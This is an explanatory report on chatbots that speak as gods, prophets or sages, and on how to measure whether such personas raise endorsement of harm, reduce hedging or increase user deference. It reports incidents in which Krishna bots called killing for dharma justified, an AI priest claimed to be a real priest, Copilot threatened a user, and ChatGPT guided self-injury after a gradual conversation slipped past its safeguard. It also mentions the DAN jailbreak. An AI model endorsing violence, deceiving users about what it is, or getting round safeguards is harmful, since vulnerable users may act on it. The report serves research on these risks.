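# Language models that speak as gods, prophets or sages: effects on endorsing harm, hedging and user deference

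## What is a sacred persona, and what would count as a change in what a model endorses?

A sacred persona is a religious character, such as a god, prophet, saint, guru or sage, that a language model is prompted to speak as. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. These models can take on almost any character, and developers have already released chatbots that answer as gods. A model speaking as a sacred figure might approve of harmful acts it would otherwise advise against, or drop doubts and qualifications it would otherwise include. Users might also rely less on their own judgement because of who seems to be speaking.

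An absolute-authority persona is any character, religious or not, whose word the prompt presents as final or infallible, such as a god or a judge who never errs. Not every sacred persona claims this authority, since a prompt can also ask for a monk full of doubts.

### The default assistant and the system prompt

A newly trained language model, called a base model, has no fixed character and continues whatever text it receives in the manner of that text. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a short history of chatbot characters, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What's the capital of France?" The model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. Researchers found that they could get an answer by formatting the input as a script with parts for a user and an "assistant",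 because the most likely next line is then a helpful reply.

Further training then develops the character. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a base model on chats that people had written, hired 40 contractors to rank replies, and used the rankings to make the preferred kind more likely. The result is the default assistant, the polite and helpful character that a model plays when nobody assigns it another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats this assistant as one of the many characters that a model learns to simulate.

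A system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's first message. Whoever runs the chatbot writes it, and it can set a name, a topic, a tone or a whole personality. Anthropic publishes the ones it uses in its Claude apps on a page called *System Prompts*. Businesses that build products on Claude write their own, and *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, allows them to assign a persona this way. It also tells Claude to assume that the user may not be able to see those instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a comparable rulebook, reserves the word "system" for OpenAI's own messages and calls the app builder's text a "developer" message, which can also assign a persona.

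The prompt "You are God. Answer as God would" is enough to give a language model a sacred persona. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that the model continues the conversation as one would expect of someone who fits the description in the prompt. Each exchange then extends or overwrites the character, rather as in improvised theatre, so users can change it too, sometimes without meaning to. In February 2024, as Understanding AI recounts, users of Microsoft's Copilot sent it a message complaining that they had to worship it under the name SupremacyAGI. Copilot took up the part, telling them "I am your superior and your master" and threatening one user with torture for disobedience. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), an essay on AI-written scripture, warns of a gentler version, suggesting that a user who wants to believe they are talking to a god-like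 being may find that the model plays the part.

Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, a request to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the default against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts truthfulness and objectivity in a stricter class, which only an explicit instruction can override. On that reading, "speak as God" permits a change in tone but not in what the model presents as true. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, which also changes between editions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the October 2026 edition drops most of the style rules and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Any measured difference between a persona and "the default" is therefore specific to one model at one date.

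### Four changes in one instruction

A role prompt gives a model more than a name. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) includes writing style, ways of thinking and personal situation in what comes with a character's background. The prompt "speak as God" changes at least four things at once: the role-play itself, the claim to final authority, the religious content and the solemn style. None of the studies below tested a god persona, but they suggest that these four things can have separate effects.

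Role-play alone may weaken the default assistant's habits, whatever character the model plays. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) included a control, a version of each model trained to speak as a person but with no particular belief, and not told to be callous or holy. Given 40 messages from users in distress, the control suggested seeking help less often than the original model did. The rate fell by 33 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 23 in Qwen3-8B and 10 in Gemma-4-E4B, though the drop in Gemma could have been chance. These models were small, and the researchers retrained them rather than prompting them to adopt a persona, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger or prompted models.

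A prompt can give any character final authority ("your rulings are never wrong") or leave it out. The most obvious effect of including it would be fewer expressions of doubt, since an infallible speaker has no reason to write "I may be mistaken".

A persona can bring religious content into a model's answers without claiming any authority, as when it speaks as a believer rather than a god. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which researchers asked two versions of a model whether it would say that same-gender attraction is natural and OK. The neutral version said yes and cited current scientific understanding. The version with a Hindu believer's personality drew instead on the Vedas, the Puranas and dharma, or righteous conduct.

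The religious framing can also come from the user. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations in which a simulated user hits his own head. When he described plain distress, the model OLMo-3-7B called the act serious and urged him to phone someone who could help. In the matched version, he called the pain a discipline like that of the prophets, and the study presents the exchange as a case of spiritual framing turning self-harm into virtue. Spiritual and messianic delusions had the highest rates of harm reinforcement in the study. Because the religious content was also delusional, the comparison cannot show how sincere, ordinary faith would affect a model's responses.

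A sacred persona also has a voice, with phrases such as "thou shalt" and "my child". Wording can affect a model's response independently of who is speaking. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models favoured a spiritual leader over a scientist on obscure New-Age statements, but favoured the scientist when the text used the vocabulary of physics. Adopting a style is also different from maintaining a role. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that instructions about style are not enough to keep a model in character over a long conversation.

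### Portrayal, endorsement and harmful compliance

Suppose a user asks a god chatbot, "My brother has left our faith. Should I lock him in his room until he repents?" Here are three made-up replies.

- "The storm god of the old tales would bar the door and call it mercy. But that is a tale. Locking your brother up would harm him, and it is a crime."
- "Yes, my child. Bar the door. What you do for his soul is right."
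- A list of ways to secure the room and keep the neighbours from noticing, with no comment on whether the user should do it.

The storm-god reply is portrayal, because it gives the character's view without offering it as advice. "Yes, my child" is endorsement, because it tells the user that the act is right. The list is harmful compliance, which is help that the model should have refused. An experiment needs to count these separately, because one can rise while another stays flat. Much of the early concern about personas focused on compliance. The "DAN" prompt of December 2022 told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules, to extract forbidden material. Understanding AI reports that developers have since mostly stopped such tricks, at least from casual users. A model could have excellent defences against them and still endorse what the brother's jailer is doing, because that endorsement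 contains no dangerous information.

A model's endorsement can do harm by itself. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) argued that it may lead users to commit acts they otherwise would not have, particularly if they see the model as an authority. The paper's greatest concern was users who had no harmful intention to begin with.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes two kinds of assertion, which helps separate performance from advice. A "sincere" assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true, while both speakers know that a "performative" one does not directly express the speaker's own views. A villain's speech in a story is performative, so it does not break any honesty rule. The constitution treats tarot similarly, in that Claude can explain what a card means without ruling on whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework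 clear. The constitution calls for more care where harm is possible.

The condition that "both speakers know" matters because users differ in what they understand. A novelist who asks for a wrathful god knows the reply is a portrayal, but a worshipper who opens an app, cannot see the system prompt and half believes that a deity is answering may not. The same words could be portrayal for the novelist and endorsement for the worshipper, so a test that records only the reply, and not what the user asked for and understood, will misclassify some cases.

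### Hedging and deference as things to count

Hedging is wording that signals doubt, limits or other views, such as "may" or "traditions differ". The simplest measure is the number of such phrases per hundred words, but it reflects style as well as doubt, since a solemn voice uses "probably" less often whatever it is claiming. Researchers can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and compare the ratings with how often it is right. This works badly for questions with no agreed answer, such as "Is it a sin to leave my husband?", although researchers can still check a reply's claim that all traditions agree. They should also report the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, because otherwise a persona that refuses the hard questions and answers the easy ones firmly would simply look confident.

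Losing hedges is harmful only where the doubt was warranted. Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, so an assistant that over-qualifies a plain fact also fails that standard.

Deference means giving up one's own judgement, or checking less, because of who is speaking. It shows in people's choices, so an experiment on it needs human participants. They can answer a question, read some advice and answer again. Half are told that the advice comes from a god persona, and half that it comes from an ordinary assistant. The wording has to be the same for both groups, or the experiment will also measure how persuasive the text is. Some of the advice has to be bad, because moving towards good advice may be sensible. It is also worth recording whether participants look anything up before deciding.

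Having models play the participants would be cheaper, but *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gives a reason not to. In one of its studies, adults lost confidence in religious beliefs when a trusted expert called the mechanism behind them "a mystery". Models told to role-play those participants started with about the right levels of confidence, but their religious confidence stayed steady.

### A worked example with invented numbers

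In a hypothetical experiment, one model receives the same 100 requests to approve a harmful act under each of four conditions. Every figure in the last column is invented.

| Condition | Role-play | Final authority | Religious content | Solemn style | Harmful acts endorsed, per 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | no | no | no | no | 2 |
| Pirate | yes | no | no | no | 11 |
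| Secular "infallible judge" | yes | yes | no | partly | 12 |
| God | yes | yes | yes | yes | 14 |

On these figures, a model speaking as God is seven times as likely to endorse harm (14 endorsements against 2), but most of the increase comes from role-play in general. The pirate, who has no scripture and no claim to be right, accounts for 9 of the 12 extra endorsements (11 minus 2), which is the estimate for role-play. Authority adds 1 (12 minus 11). The remaining 2 (14 minus 12) are the estimate for sacredness, meaning the religious content and any solemnity the judge lacked. Banning god chatbots while keeping pirate ones would therefore leave most of the effect in place.

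Even the 2-point difference between god and judge is doubtful, because with 100 trials per condition its 95% interval runs from about -7 to 11 points. A study would need roughly 4,400 trials per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The pirate scored 9 points above the default assistant, and the interval for that difference, about 2 to 16 points, excludes zero.

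The choice of control matters as much as the sample. Pirates are criminals, so the 9 points attributed to role-play may reflect a lawless character more than role-play in general. If a baker persona scored 4 (also invented), role-play would account for 2 points and authority for 8. Several harmless characters make a better baseline than one colourful one. Other controls can further separate the features combined in the god persona: a god who speaks plain modern English, a judge who speaks like the King James Bible, a monk who admits doubt, and the default assistant with scripture pasted into its prompt. The effects of these features may not simply add up. For example, scripture might have no effect when the monk quotes it but a large effect when a god does.

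### When another model does the scoring

Thousands of replies are too many to read by hand, so researchers commonly have a second model label them. The study of first-person training, for instance, used GPT-4o to judge replies to the 313 harmful requests of a test called StrongREJECT. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out what this does to the numbers. A scoring model has a sensitivity, the share of real cases that it catches, and a specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly passes over. The rate it reports is

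reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

When the true rate is low, false alarms dominate. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Apply those values to the invented experiment and the default assistant's 2% becomes 31%, while the god's 14% becomes 38%. The default assistant now looks dangerous, and the gap has shrunk from 12 points to 7. If the error rates are known, the formula runs backwards:

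true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

That repair works only if the scorer errs equally often on every condition, and there is good reason to doubt that it does with personas. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, as when someone quotes a slur to object to it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how software that misses the difference can classify replies to hate speech as hateful. A scorer with the same weakness would mark the storm-god reply as an endorsement, and a god persona produces many more replies of that sort than a default assistant does. Suppose a judge persona and a god persona both endorse harm in 12% of trials, and the scorer catches 90% of those endorsements but wrongly flags 2% of the judge's harmless replies and 6% of the god's. The scorer would report endorsement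 rates of 12.6% for the judge and 16.1% for the god, a 3.5-point "sacredness effect" that comes entirely from scoring error.

A grader's errors can be this uneven when it compares two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case study in which one model graded two others on biology questions. The grader's quality, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where zero is no better than chance. In one comparison from the case study, a correction that assumed equal error rates gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Comparisons are most vulnerable to such errors when the scores are close, as they are for the judge and the god.

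To fix this, people need to label a sample of replies from each persona separately, which takes a lot of work. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled replies narrow the interval for a single rate to just under 10 points, which is still five times the invented gap between judge and god. Their method also treats the human labels as correct, but two careful readers may well disagree about whether a reply in God's voice was advice or role-play.

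## What have chatbots that speak as gods said about violence?

In 2023 several Indian chatbots that answered as the Hindu god Krishna told journalists that killing can be right when it is a duty. These are the best-known cases of a sacred persona endorsing harm, but they are old. GitaGPT, the first of the bots, ran on GPT-3, which is several generations older than OpenAI's 2026 models.

Sukuru Sai Vineet, a 23-year-old Google employee in Bengaluru, launched GitaGPT that February as a weekend project. It drew its answers from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture of 700 verses, and its search box read "What troubles you, my child?" At least four similar bots followed within months, some handling up to 50,000 queries a day. Nirant Kasliwal, a machine learning consultant, estimated that making one cost under $10, since the holy book is free.

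Nooreyezdan (2023), writing for the news site Rest of World, counted at least five Gita bots, several of which answered as Krishna. Three said that killing another person is acceptable if it is one's dharma, or duty. CBC News also reported in 2023 that several of the bots gave this answer consistently, so it was probably not a one-off.

Ali ran the largest test, reported in *When Bhagavad Gita Goes GPT, What Happens to Priests?*, an article for the Indian news site The Quint. Ali gave the bots more than 120 prompts, on politics as well as violence, and found that they frequently condoned violence. Vineet's bot replied that "disbelievers are misguided and doomed to destruction", which is a claim about the fate of unbelievers and does not tell the user to do anything. The answer about duty goes further, because it gives permission to kill to a user who believes he has such a duty. Ali also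 recalls that a Quran chatbot, Ask Quran, had advised users earlier that year to "kill the polytheist".

Vikas Sahu built a separate bot, also called GitaGPT, while he was a business student in Rajasthan, and he says it gained 100,000 users within days. In the BBC's *People are using AI to talk to God*, he confirmed that the bot, speaking as Krishna, had once said that "killing in order to protect dharma is justified". He then retrained it and added safeguards.

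### The battlefield behind the answer

The Gita is a conversation about whether to kill. It is part of the Mahabharata, an epic about a war between two branches of a royal family, and opens just before the decisive battle. Arjuna, a warrior prince, sees cousins, elders and his own teachers in the opposing army. He puts down his bow and says he would rather die than kill them. Krishna, who is driving his chariot, tells him to fight.

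Krishna gives Arjuna several reasons to fight. The self is eternal, so no one can truly kill it. Arjuna belongs to the warrior class, whose duty is to fight in a just war. A person should do their duty without attachment to the outcome. Then, at Arjuna's request, Krishna reveals his universal form, in which he will one day destroy the universe, and Arjuna sees the warriors of both armies rushing into its mouths like moths into a fire. The New York Review of Books calls this vision Krishna's most persuasive argument, so overwhelming that Arjuna cannot refuse it. So the scripture these bots imitate is about a man who drops his moral objection to killing, partly because a god is speaking to him.

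In the Gita, Krishna's answer to the question "Is it all right to kill if it is my dharma?" is yes, so a model that plays him by continuing the conversation as he would has an obvious precedent for saying yes. Vineet gave Ali much the same explanation, pointing out that the book is set on a battlefield and involves "a lot of bloodbath".

But the chatbots imitate Krishna's advice without the conditions under which he gave it. Krishna is speaking to a soldier who is about to fight a battle and whose duties come from his birth and position. A chatbot's user could be anyone, with any idea of what dharma demands. Aaryaa Joshi, a Sanskrit researcher whom Ali interviewed, objected that each verse has four parts and that nobody can take one part and claim that Hinduism allows killing. The Gita also lists non-violence among the divine qualities, and Gandhi read its battle as an allegory of an inner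 struggle. Near the end, Krishna tells Arjuna to think over what he has heard and then do as he chooses. A bot could have stayed in character and asked the user what duty he had in mind.

Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of Joshi's point in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*. They argue that any reading of the Gita comes from a particular tradition, so a bot that gives one confident answer favors one tradition over others even when it looks neutral.

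Ravi Tiwari (not his real name), a priest, gave Ali an answer close to the bots'. He quoted a saying, which he attributed to the Mahabharata, that non-violence is the ultimate dharma and so is violence in the service of dharma. In his school of Hindu thought, he said, killing for the sake of dharma counts as supreme dharma. The bots' answer therefore had some basis as a description of one Hindu view. But Tiwari was explaining a doctrine to a reporter, who could tell that it was one school's opinion. The bot answered as Krishna to a person who had asked about their own conduct, which moves the answer from portrayal towards endorsement.

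### Krishna's voice, the Gita's text or GPT-3?

None of these reports included a test of the same model on the same questions without the Krishna persona, so the answers could have come from the persona, the scripture or GPT-3 itself.

Kasliwal blamed the scripture, telling Ali that if it has promoted or allowed violence, "so will the bot". Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* describes a counterexample. Raihan Khan, a student in Kolkata, built QuranGPT in 2023 to answer questions from the Quran. During a software update, he briefly saw users' questions, including "Can I beat my wife?" The bot had urged discussion and non-violence, even though translators often render a much-disputed verse of the Quran (4:34) as allowing a husband to strike his wife. This suggests that a chatbot does not always repeat a permission for violence found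 in its scripture. However, this is a single exchange recalled by the bot's own maker. OpenAI may also have trained its models harder against domestic violence than against abstract talk of righteous killing, which could explain the milder answer. Another possible reason is that QuranGPT was not presented as God speaking.

Some of what the Gita bots said certainly came from GPT-3. Most of them praised India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS, though the Gita is some two thousand years old and mentions neither. Kasliwal's explanation was that such bots keep most of what the underlying OpenAI model has learned, including its flaws, unless the developer adds careful restrictions. Some of the model's tendency to decline questions also remained. When Ali asked one bot about Nathuram Godse, who assassinated Gandhi, it replied that it could not answer.

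"Is it OK to kill if it is my dharma?" assumes that the killing is a duty, so the bot has to do little more than report what the Gita says. A better test of endorsement would be "My neighbour has insulted my family. Should I kill him?", because the bot would have to judge for itself whether any duty exists. The journalists also chose prompts likely to produce bad answers, which is a reasonable way to find out whether a product can fail but a poor way to learn how often it does. Ali's article gives examples but no tally, so readers can't tell whether a tenth of the answers condoned violence or nine tenths.

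### Father Justin, the priest who said he was real

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay Catholic advocacy group in California, released an animated AI priest called Father Justin to answer questions about the faith. The group's president wrote that it had chosen a priest "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority" and out of respect for the clergy (Check, 2024, *Just “Justin” for Now*). Its IT director had been confident that users would not mistake the character for a human, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

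The Father Justin chatbot encouraged users to mistake it for a real priest. Al-Sibai's *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers* describes an exchange in which it claimed to be a priest living in Assisi. The bot took questions only by microphone and often misunderstood them, and it answered one about Israel and Palestine with "I am as real as the faith we share." It also told a user that it was fine to baptise a baby in Gatorade, whereas Catholic baptism requires water. Father Justin did not endorse violence in these exchanges, but it gave false answers with a priest's authority.

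Father Justin behaved worse with some users than with others. *Electric Priest*, an article in the Catholic magazine The Lamp, reports that in normal conversation the bot was clear that it could not forgive sins or perform a priest's other functions. When other users asked for absolution, it gave them the standard formula. Anyone who had read only the screenshots on social media would have thought that it gave out sacraments freely.

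Within days Catholic Answers removed the title and the clerical clothes and made the character a lay theologian. When Al-Sibai questioned it again, it replied that it had never been a priest and was "also an AI, not a real man". This is the closest public case to a before-and-after comparison of a sacred persona, because the role changed while the app and its purpose stayed the same. It suggests that the role affected what the bot claimed about itself. It cannot show that the role caused the bad advice, because Check also promised to keep correcting errors in the app, and nobody repeated the earlier questions systematically.

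### The spread of religious chatbots in 2025 and 2026

These products are called "godbots", a term the anthropologist Webb Keane says he coined with the legal scholar Scott Shapiro, in an interview in the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023). The label covers quite different products, only some of which speak as a god.

Jesus is a popular persona for these chatbots. The app Text with Jesus has thousands of paying subscribers, according to Dawn's *People of faith divided as AI enters religion* (2025), and also offers Mary, Joseph and nearly all of the twelve apostles. Associated Press' *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* describes another company that sells video calls with an AI Jesus for $1.99 a minute. A service called ChatWithGod.ai greeted one user as "my child", according to Daily Asian Age's *Spiritual guidance through apps is the latest craze* (2025). The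 same article reports the prayer app Bible Chat's claim to have more than 25 million users, though using a Bible app is not the same as consulting a chatbot that claims to be God.

Chatbots that speak as Hindu deities also remain available. *OMG! AI've Got A Godly Advice* (Coutinho, 2 December 2026) describes bots such as Ask Krishna and Ask Hanuman, and reports experts' concerns about privacy and emotional dependence. Sahu's GitaGPT still offers advice through avatars of Krishna. In Associated Press' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), Sahu said he trusts it because it rests on the word of God, and asked, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" But his bot had called killing justified while speaking as Krishna. Even someone who believes Krishna cannot err has no reason to believe the same of a model imitating him.

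Other AI figures are presented as teachers and clergy. Religion News Service reported in August 2026 on Yang Mun, an AI-generated monk with more than 2.5 million Instagram followers. One of his videos recommended three days of coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back and hip pain, and his accounts sell books and a healing programme. "Rabbi Goldman", another invented figure, drew more than 1.5 million followers with antisemitic material about Jews and money before the platform removed the account. People choose which videos of these characters to post, so the videos show how people use religious characters but provide little evidence of how a model answers when it has a sacred persona. By contrast, when a user asked Shaykh AI, a chatbot built on the teachings of a Sufi teacher in Vancouver, it said it was neither human nor a spiritual authority.

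Few people have tested what the newer bots say about harm. In The Conversation's *There bot for the grace of god* (2025), the philosopher Anné Verhoef describes putting the same questions, none of them about violence, to five Jesus chatbots. No church had developed or endorsed any of the bots. Four said they were Jesus, and the fifth called itself "but a humble vessel". When asked whether hell exists, three of the four that claimed to be Jesus said yes without qualification, while the fourth and the "humble vessel" bot began more cautiously. Five bots from five different developers are too few to show a pattern.

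Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University tried Hindu chatbots during a study of AI and religion in Britain, and they write in Asia Times (2026) that the bots at times justified violence as "your duty". Of the later reports, only this one suggests that chatbots still gave such answers after 2023. The evidence is weak because the article does not say which bots they tried, what they asked or how often the answer came up. The answers could also have come from 2023 models, since old bots can stay online long after their developers stop working on them. The developers of KhalsaGPT, a Sikh chatbot, told the same researchers that they had stopped active work on it about two years earlier, though the website might still be up.

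More systematic tests of religious advice in general have begun to appear. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) gives models fixed scenarios with scoring rules written in advance. In one, a user at risk of self-harm that night wants a prayer and does not want to confide in another person. A good reply is warm but also directs the user to human or emergency help, and this referral counts for 30% of the score, as much as the theological and pastoral quality. A reply fails if it uses religious language to discourage the user from calling the emergency services. The model is not told to speak as God in this scenario, but the same requests and scoring would work on a model that was.

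### ChatGPT and Molech

A model can give dangerous religious guidance without being told to play a sacred figure. The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) describes how a reporter and two colleagues asked ChatGPT in July 2025 about Molech, a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice. They assigned no persona and began with innocuous questions. When the conversations moved on to ritual offerings, ChatGPT gave guidance for a blood offering that involved self-injury, and it encouraged the reporter, who had admitted to being nervous. When asked whether one can honourably end another person's life, it answered that sometimes one can. All three journalists got similar results in separate chats, on free and paid versions.

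The guidance on self-injury was harmful compliance in the sense used earlier, and is arguably worse than anything on record from the Gita bots. When the reporter asked ChatGPT directly for instructions on self-injury, it gave the number of a crisis hotline, so a safeguard existed but failed in the ritual conversation. The religious framing may have been responsible, but the ritual chats were also longer and reached the dangerous request by small steps, which can make a model less likely to refuse on any subject. The Atlantic concedes that very few queries are likely to lead there so easily, and the result applies to ChatGPT as it was in mid-2025.

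The Atlantic describes the chatbot as having "played spiritual guru". It offered the journalists rites with grand names and told one of them that the conversation was an initiation. Nobody had assigned it the role of guru, and it seems to have picked that up from the subject and from users who played along. The Gita reports lacked a comparison with the default assistant, and this case makes such a comparison harder to design. Single questions may show a large difference between a god persona and the default assistant, but after twenty messages about ritual the default assistant may be speaking as a guru too. The control conversations therefore have to be as long as the ones people actually have.

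## Do assigned personas change a model's moral judgements?

Assigned personas change models' moral judgements. But no published controlled study seems to have tested whether a god, prophet or guru persona makes a model endorse more harm. The closest experiments used personas of ordinary people, prison guards, a Socratic sage and a guardian angel.

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested four personas, including a sage and a guardian angel, on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each persona responded to six moral dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud at work. The 360 replies were rated from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy, on which "You must" scores low and "Only you can decide" scores high. The sage scored highest on autonomy, but its prompt told it to behave like Socrates, refusing direct answers and asking questions.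 The guardian angel spoke like a sympathetic therapist and was strong on emotional support. Neither of these two personas claimed religious authority.

Wu and colleagues did not measure harm or include a condition without a persona. One researcher rated about 80% of the sample alone, and a Socratic style is easy to recognise even with the labels removed. Still, their sage left the decision to the user, whereas people might fear that a sage chatbot would decide for them. The word "sage" in a prompt may matter less than the description that follows it.

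In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues gave ChatGPT personas such as the boxer Muhammad Ali and collected more than half a million replies. Toxicity rose as much as sixfold, depending on the persona. Toxicity here means rude or hateful language, so the measure could miss a reply that endorses violence politely.

### Moral susceptibility and moral robustness

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) ran a much broader test in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They told 15 models to role-play 100 characters, from a jazz pianist to an insurance claims adjuster, and to answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. This psychological survey has 30 questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 5, about five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity. Each model answered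 every question ten times as each character, for a total of 30,000 answers per model.

Moral robustness describes how steady a model is when the same character answers the same question again. For each character and question, the researchers calculate the standard deviation of the ten ratings, a measure of how much they vary. They then average these figures and invert the result:

robustness = 1 ÷ (average standard deviation across repeats).

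Moral susceptibility describes how far the characters differ from one another. For each question, the researchers take every character's mean rating and calculate the standard deviation of those means. They then average over the 30 questions:

susceptibility = average over questions of (standard deviation of the characters' mean ratings).

Suppose a model plays two characters, a monk who always rates a question 5 and a gambler who always rates it 1. Each character's ratings never vary, so the model is perfectly robust. The two means differ by 4 points, which gives a susceptibility of 2, higher than that of any model in the study. So a "robust" model may play a cruel character very consistently rather than resist the persona.

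Robustness, which is higher when a model's repeated answers vary less, ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4 (a variation of about 0.3 rating points) to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.01 points). Susceptibility, which measures how much the answers depend on the assigned character, differed less between models, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in the middle at 0.75, so the character affected its answers about as much as it affected other models' answers.

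Costa and colleagues attribute this difference to the two stages of training. Models first learn from large collections of text, which overlap a good deal between companies. They all learn from that text how a traditionalist or a football fan talks about right and wrong, so their susceptibility is similar. Each company then trains its models further in its own way to shape their behaviour, which could make some families much more robust than others. Family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and model size had no systematic effect.

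This is a reasonable explanation, but the researchers did not retrain any model to test it. Family also accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility. With only 15 models, that could be chance, but it doesn't rule out an effect of family. The robustness figures also depend on temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely answer. The main test used a very low temperature, 0.1. In the five OpenAI models that the researchers tested at several temperatures, robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose, and the models became more alike.

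Neither number measures whether personas make a model's judgements worse. If all 100 characters moved the answers equally far from the default assistant's, susceptibility would be zero. The average scores are more useful for that. Costa and colleagues picked out the three characters below because they caused large shifts.

| Character | Harm | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
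| No persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Traditionalist about Christmas | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Hardcore Galatasaray football fan | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Sceptical statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

The traditionalist's description mentions only a firm belief that Christmas belongs in December. This persona more than doubled the model's purity score and raised its authority score by 2 points, but barely changed its concern about harm. The statistician persona, whose description is about misreading a type of data analysis, scored lowest on concern about harm. So a persona can make a model give much more weight to purity and authority without giving less to harm.

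This is mildly reassuring about sacred personas, but the questionnaire measures each concern separately. A user whose brother has left the faith needs advice on what to do when purity and harm conflict, and a model that scores high on both could prioritise either. The 100 characters also included no god, prophet or sage, and only two were plainly religious (a devout family member and a sceptical pastor).

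### When a religious persona stops a model from answering

Models sometimes refuse to answer as a character. Costa and colleagues dropped a character from a model's results if even one question had no valid rating. In another experiment, one model gave hardly any valid answers when assigned a religious persona.

In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups. They gave these to three models under 14 personas, one of which began "You are a very religious person". They counted an answer as valid if the model clearly chose one of the two options.

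| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Very religious | 89.9% | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| Not religious | 97.4% | 78.7% | 67.1% |
| Conservative | 97.4% | 99.8% | 7.2% |
| Man | 96.6% | 98.7% | 11.4% |

Llama 2's share of clear answers fell from 93.2% to 6.0% with the religious persona. In the other responses it refused or did not clearly choose, so the fall does not show that it approved of more harm. If most of those responses were refusals, as seems likely, the persona made Llama 2 more cautious, the opposite of what happened with the Krishna bots. The effect was not specific to religion, since telling the model that it was a man had nearly the same result. The remaining 6% is only about 600 answers, which may come from an unusual set of dilemmas, so they are a poor guide to what a "religious" Llama 2 prefers.

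*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found similar refusals on harmless tasks. It tested 16 models with personas based on gender, race, religion and disability, asking for judgements such as how offensive a text was. A Llama 2 model similar in size to the one in the driverless car test refused 77% of the offensiveness questions, while Llama 3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Refusals also fell almost to zero in the newest Qwen models, though Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. The result for the religious persona is therefore probably due more to Llama 2 than to religion.

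However, refusal rates differed between religions. Averaged over models and tasks, they were 8.3% for a Muslim persona, 5.6% for a Christian one and 4.5% for an atheist one. Researchers who tested only a Christian god could miss this difference, and those who compared a Muslim prophet with a secular judge could mistake it for an effect of the persona being sacred.

GPT-4o answered most of the dilemmas under every persona, so its preferences are easier to interpret. Political personas changed those preferences more than religious ones did. With a progressive persona, GPT-4o reversed its usual preference for saving people of higher social status. Human progressives and conservatives had given similar answers to the same kinds of dilemma, so the model exaggerated a difference that is small in people. It may exaggerate religious differences too, in which case a model playing a believer would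 be a poor guide to what believers think. Somebody dies whichever way the car turns, so even a strange choice here is not an endorsement of harm in the way that telling a user to kill would be.

### Politics, personality and taking sides

Most persona studies change one trait at a time. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied six together: age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The researchers created 500 characters and gave them 131 relationship disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The characters rated each dispute from 1 (the poster is strongly to blame) to 5 (the other party is strongly to blame). The researchers chose disputes that had divided human readers, with an average human rating of 3.

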